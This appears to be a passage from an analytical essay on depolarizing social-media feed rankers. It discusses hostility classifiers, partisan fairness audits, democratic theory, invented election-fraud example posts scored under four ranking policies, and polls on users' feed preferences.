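A rule that doesn't mention party can also affect one side more than the other. The hostility classifier used on X flagged a somewhat larger share of political posts in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats'. Piccardi and colleagues call their approach bipartisan because it made readers slightly friendlier, with no detectable difference by party, but that doesn't show that it moved conservative and liberal authors' posts down the feed equally.

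Defenders can correctly reply that a fair rule will produce unequal totals if one side posts more insults, so the totals alone don't show whether the rule is fair. A better test would give the classifier thousands of pairs of posts that differ only in the party they attack. If "Republican voters are traitors" and "Democratic voters are traitors" get the same score, and other pairs do too, the difference in totals probably comes from what people post. However, some accusations are true of only one party, so swapping the names can also change whether a post is true. The test also requires someone to identify the parties, so a company with no political information could not answer the complaint.

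### Hidden influence and reuse to divide people

Most participants in the experiment on X said that the extension had not affected their experience. If users of a commercial feed noticed as little, a company would be changing how millions of them feel about their political opponents without the users knowing. Helberger (2019) warns in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* that there is a fine line between informing or educating people and manipulating them.

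The usual reply is that an engagement-based ranker influences people just as invisibly. Switching on X's ranked feed changed some political opinions within seven weeks, and few users are likely to have expected this. This is a good argument against the view that keeping the present ranker avoids influence, but it doesn't justify secrecy. A company could announce what it demotes and let people turn the rule off. It is unclear whether the effect would persist after such an announcement, because the researchers told participants only the essentials about the study's purpose.

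The same tools could help someone who wants division. *Detecting Polarized Topics Using Partisanship-aware Contextualized Topic Embeddings*, the paper that introduced PaCTE, justifies the method as a way to identify polarized topics early and so help to mitigate conflict. Kristina Lerman, one of its researchers, told Ballon, in *Measuring Media Polarization*, that adversaries try to exploit culture wars on social media and that PaCTE is a tool for identifying "such opportunities for manipulation". A list of the subjects that divide a country most is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, though presumably the idea is that defenders would find these topics first.

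Hostility classifiers, too, can be used either to reduce partisan animosity or to increase it. In the experiment on X, adding a few hostile posts to people's feeds made them feel colder towards the other party by about as much as demoting a much larger number of hostile posts made them feel warmer.

One reply is that people who want division hardly need this research. The Internet Research Agency found its audiences with ordinary advertising tools, and anyone can now build a hostility classifier by prompting a general-purpose language model. This argument is persuasive for tools that judge text, but less so for stored profiles of users. A platform that keeps a political score for every user to balance their feeds already holds much of what a hostile new owner, a government or a thief would need to target users by their politics. The risk of misuse is therefore a good reason to keep users'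 leanings out of the ranker and to delete them after an audit, but a weak reason to avoid labelling articles.

### Justified anger and false balance

Most of these arguments assume that less partisan hostility is better. In *A review and provocation*, Kreiss and McGregor (2023) challenge that assumption. They argue that political identities largely follow social groups, and that some groups have more power than others. When a less powerful group demands equality, members of the dominant group see a threat to their status and resist, and the political camps move apart. Polarization may then be "a necessary outgrowth of efforts to achieve democracy". Researchers often compare the present with a less polarized past, but Kreiss and McGregor note that both American parties generally upheld authoritarian white rule in the South during that period.

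Kreiss and McGregor give the racial attitudes of white Americans as an example. The gap between white Democrats and white Republicans has grown, mainly because white Democrats have become more sympathetic to Black Americans. Kreiss and McGregor regard this as a good development, but it would count as a problem under a measure of the distance between the parties.

They also object that much research condemns moral language and refusal to compromise regardless of the cause they serve, as if Black Lives Matter were equivalent to Stop the Steal, the campaign to overturn Donald Trump's defeat in 2020. Similarly, a news ranker that gives each side half of the space can make a well-settled question look open. A designer can avoid this by removing unreliable reports before balancing the rest, so that readers get, for example, a conservative and a liberal account of the same court ruling. But people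 then have to agree on who judges reliability, and the FTC's dispute with NewsGuard shows how hard that can be.

Demoting anger also creates a problem for movements for equality, which often depend on emotional and moral appeals. Suppose an activist writes after a police shooting, "Their voters have blood on their hands. Stop making deals with them, and keep them away from our marches." The AAPA classifier would probably detect four attitudes, enough to demote the post: dislike of the other party's supporters, opposition to cooperation, unwillingness to mix with the other side and a one-sided view of a political issue. The classifier cannot account for whether the anger is justified.

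*Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021) quotes a paper in which Jonathan Stray, who later worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, proposes a different aim of making conflict more constructive rather than suppressing it. A ranker with this aim should keep the demand for police reform visible and demote only the contempt. The aim is sensible, but current rankers move whole posts, and the demand and the contempt often appear in the same post. Rewarding compassion and personal stories may do less damage, since an angry witness's account of the shooting could still score well.

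Kreiss and McGregor show that a just movement can cause polarization, but it doesn't follow that insults help the movement or that reducing them would hold it back. They also accept that polarization becomes dangerous when each side stops seeing the other as legitimate or stops expecting it to respect free elections. Their advice that platforms should solve "for democracy, not polarization" would require a company to judge which movements are democratic, which takes far more political judgment than assigning a left-right label. They describe the Republican Party as increasingly antidemocratic, so a platform that adopted their analysis would probably treat the two parties differently on purpose. Many users would see that as favoring one party.

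Their criticism of the feeling thermometer is harder to answer. A rating of 10 for the other party may reflect prejudice, or it may be a reasonable response to something the party did. A ranker built to raise that rating will be judged successful whether it reduces prejudice or weakens a reasonable response.

### Four models of democracy

Helberger uses four models to explain why people who agree about the evidence may still want different rankers. Three come from widely used theories of democracy, and Helberger sketches the fourth, the critical model, more briefly. The first three columns of the table summarise these descriptions, and the last lists the information each ranker would probably need.

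| Model | What the ranker should do | Tone | Political information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Follow people's own interests and let them choose how ranking works | No preferred tone | Only what users choose to give |
| Participatory | Represent the main political views in proportion and encourage people to take part | Can be emotional and rousing | Leaning of content, and of users if it nudges them out of a bubble |
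| Deliberative | Give views equal space and show people ideas that challenge their own | Rational and consensus-seeking | Leaning of content and users |
| Critical | Promote minority and marginalized voices | Emotional and provocative | Which voices are marginalized |

A ranker that calms political conflict fits the deliberative model best. Under the participatory model, a calm feed could fail if it left people uninterested in voting or joining a campaign, although Helberger says a gentler tone suits this model when the goal is tolerance. Under the critical model, a ranker would deliberately promote some posts that a depolarizing ranker pushes down. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that the debate also wrongly neglects agonism, a family of theories in which conflict is a lasting and valuable part of politics.

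The models also differ on filter bubbles. In the liberal model, a narrow selection can help people become experts on a subject. In the participatory and critical models, a bubble can give marginalized people a place to build confidence before they speak to everyone else. Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard for a democratic recommender. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) turned this kind of theory into five diversity metrics, which RADio later developed further.

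Helberger's liberal model requires a recommender to truly reflect what people want. An ordinary engagement-based feed resembles this model because it responds to what people do, but Twitter's ranked feed did not meet the requirement for politics, since users preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. The liberal model is therefore a better argument for giving people control than for predicting their clicks.

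### Four policies for a feed full of fraud accusations

Suppose a right-leaning candidate narrowly loses a national election and accusations of fraud fill a supporter's feed. The table shows four invented posts and the scores that the AAPA classifier would probably give them. The classifier demotes posts that score at least 4.

| Post | Probable score |
|---|---|
| "They stole it. Their voters are traitors. Throw out the result and never work with them again." | 4 |
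| "One county counted 10,000 votes from dead people." (False, and without a source) | 1 |
| A news report that a judge dismissed a fraud lawsuit for lack of evidence | 0 |
| An election worker writes, "Their lies got me death threats. Don't trust that party and don't make deals with it." | 2 to 4 |

With *no awareness*, the company labels neither posts nor users by political leaning. An engagement-based ranker puts the "traitors" post first if it predicts many replies. The company can lower the weight on replies, but it can't tell whether the accusations mainly reach the losing candidate's supporters.

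With *awareness for audits only*, auditors estimate the political leaning of posts and of a sample of users, but the ranker has no access to these estimates. The auditors might find that fraud accusations make up 12% of right-leaning users' ranked feeds and 4% of their chronological feeds, but 2% of both feeds for left-leaning users. If the two groups are the same size, an auditor without political labels would see only that the average rose from 3% to 7%, and would miss that the ranker had tripled exposure for one group and left the other's unchanged. The audit changes users' feeds only if the company or a regulator acts on it.

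*Awareness under the user's control* lets the reader choose. One person might ask for fewer insults and another for more reports from the other side. Users who want political balancing could state their views, so the company would not have to infer them. Asking openly also makes it easier to get the explicit consent that EU law may require. But someone convinced of the fraud has little reason to ask for the report on the judge's decision, and might choose a feed with even more accusations.

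*Depolarization by default* would make the feed calmer but not necessarily more accurate. It demotes the "traitors" post for everyone, but leaves the false claim about dead voters in place because the wording is calm. It may also demote the election worker's complaint. A version that requires approval from supporters of both parties could also hold back the accurate court report if the model predicts that Republicans would dislike it.

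| Policy | What it needs to know | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| No awareness | Engagement history | The company |
| Awareness for audits only | Leaning of posts and of a sample of users | Auditors measure, and the company or a regulator decides what to change |
| Awareness under the user's control | Leaning or hostility of posts, and any views users choose to state | Each user, within the options the company offers |
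| Depolarization by default | Hostility of posts, and in some versions how each party's supporters would react | The company, unless users can opt out |

None of these policies determines whether fraud took place. *A Review and Provocation*, a summary from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, contrasts Black Lives Matter activists, who call for greater equality, with Stop the Steal activists, who seek to overturn elections. Neither a leaning score nor a hostility score measures that difference. Election fraud does sometimes happen, so a platform that demoted the whole subject could hide a real crime. Demoting posts that express contempt is safer, because someone with evidence can present it without calling anyone a traitor. Courts, journalists and systems such as Community Notes still have to check the evidence.

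A platform could also combine the policies by demoting hostile posts by default, letting users switch this off, and having auditors check whether the rule treats attacks on both parties alike. Only the auditors would then need to know anyone's political leaning.

### What users say they want

Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on the poll, adds that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age. In an earlier YouGov poll, 76% called chronological display a good idea and 48% said so of algorithmic ordering. At least 24% must have approved of both, which suggests that many people would accept a choice of feeds.

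People may not use the feed they say they prefer. Most participants in the 2023 experiment on X had been using the ranked feed, although a chronological one was available. The experiment covered a single platform and took place three years before the latest poll, so the two are only roughly comparable. But if most people stay with the feed they are given, the company's default will affect more of them than any optional setting.

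Polls on government regulation of social media have produced conflicting results. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies*, report that a bipartisan majority wants more government rules for these companies. In late 2025, Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* found that 56% opposed a government role in overseeing or regulating major platforms and 32% supported one. Wording may explain part of the difference. The newer poll covered age checks to keep young children off social media, while a question about government oversight may make people think of censorship. General support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that people would want a government, or a company, to decide how much political anger they see.
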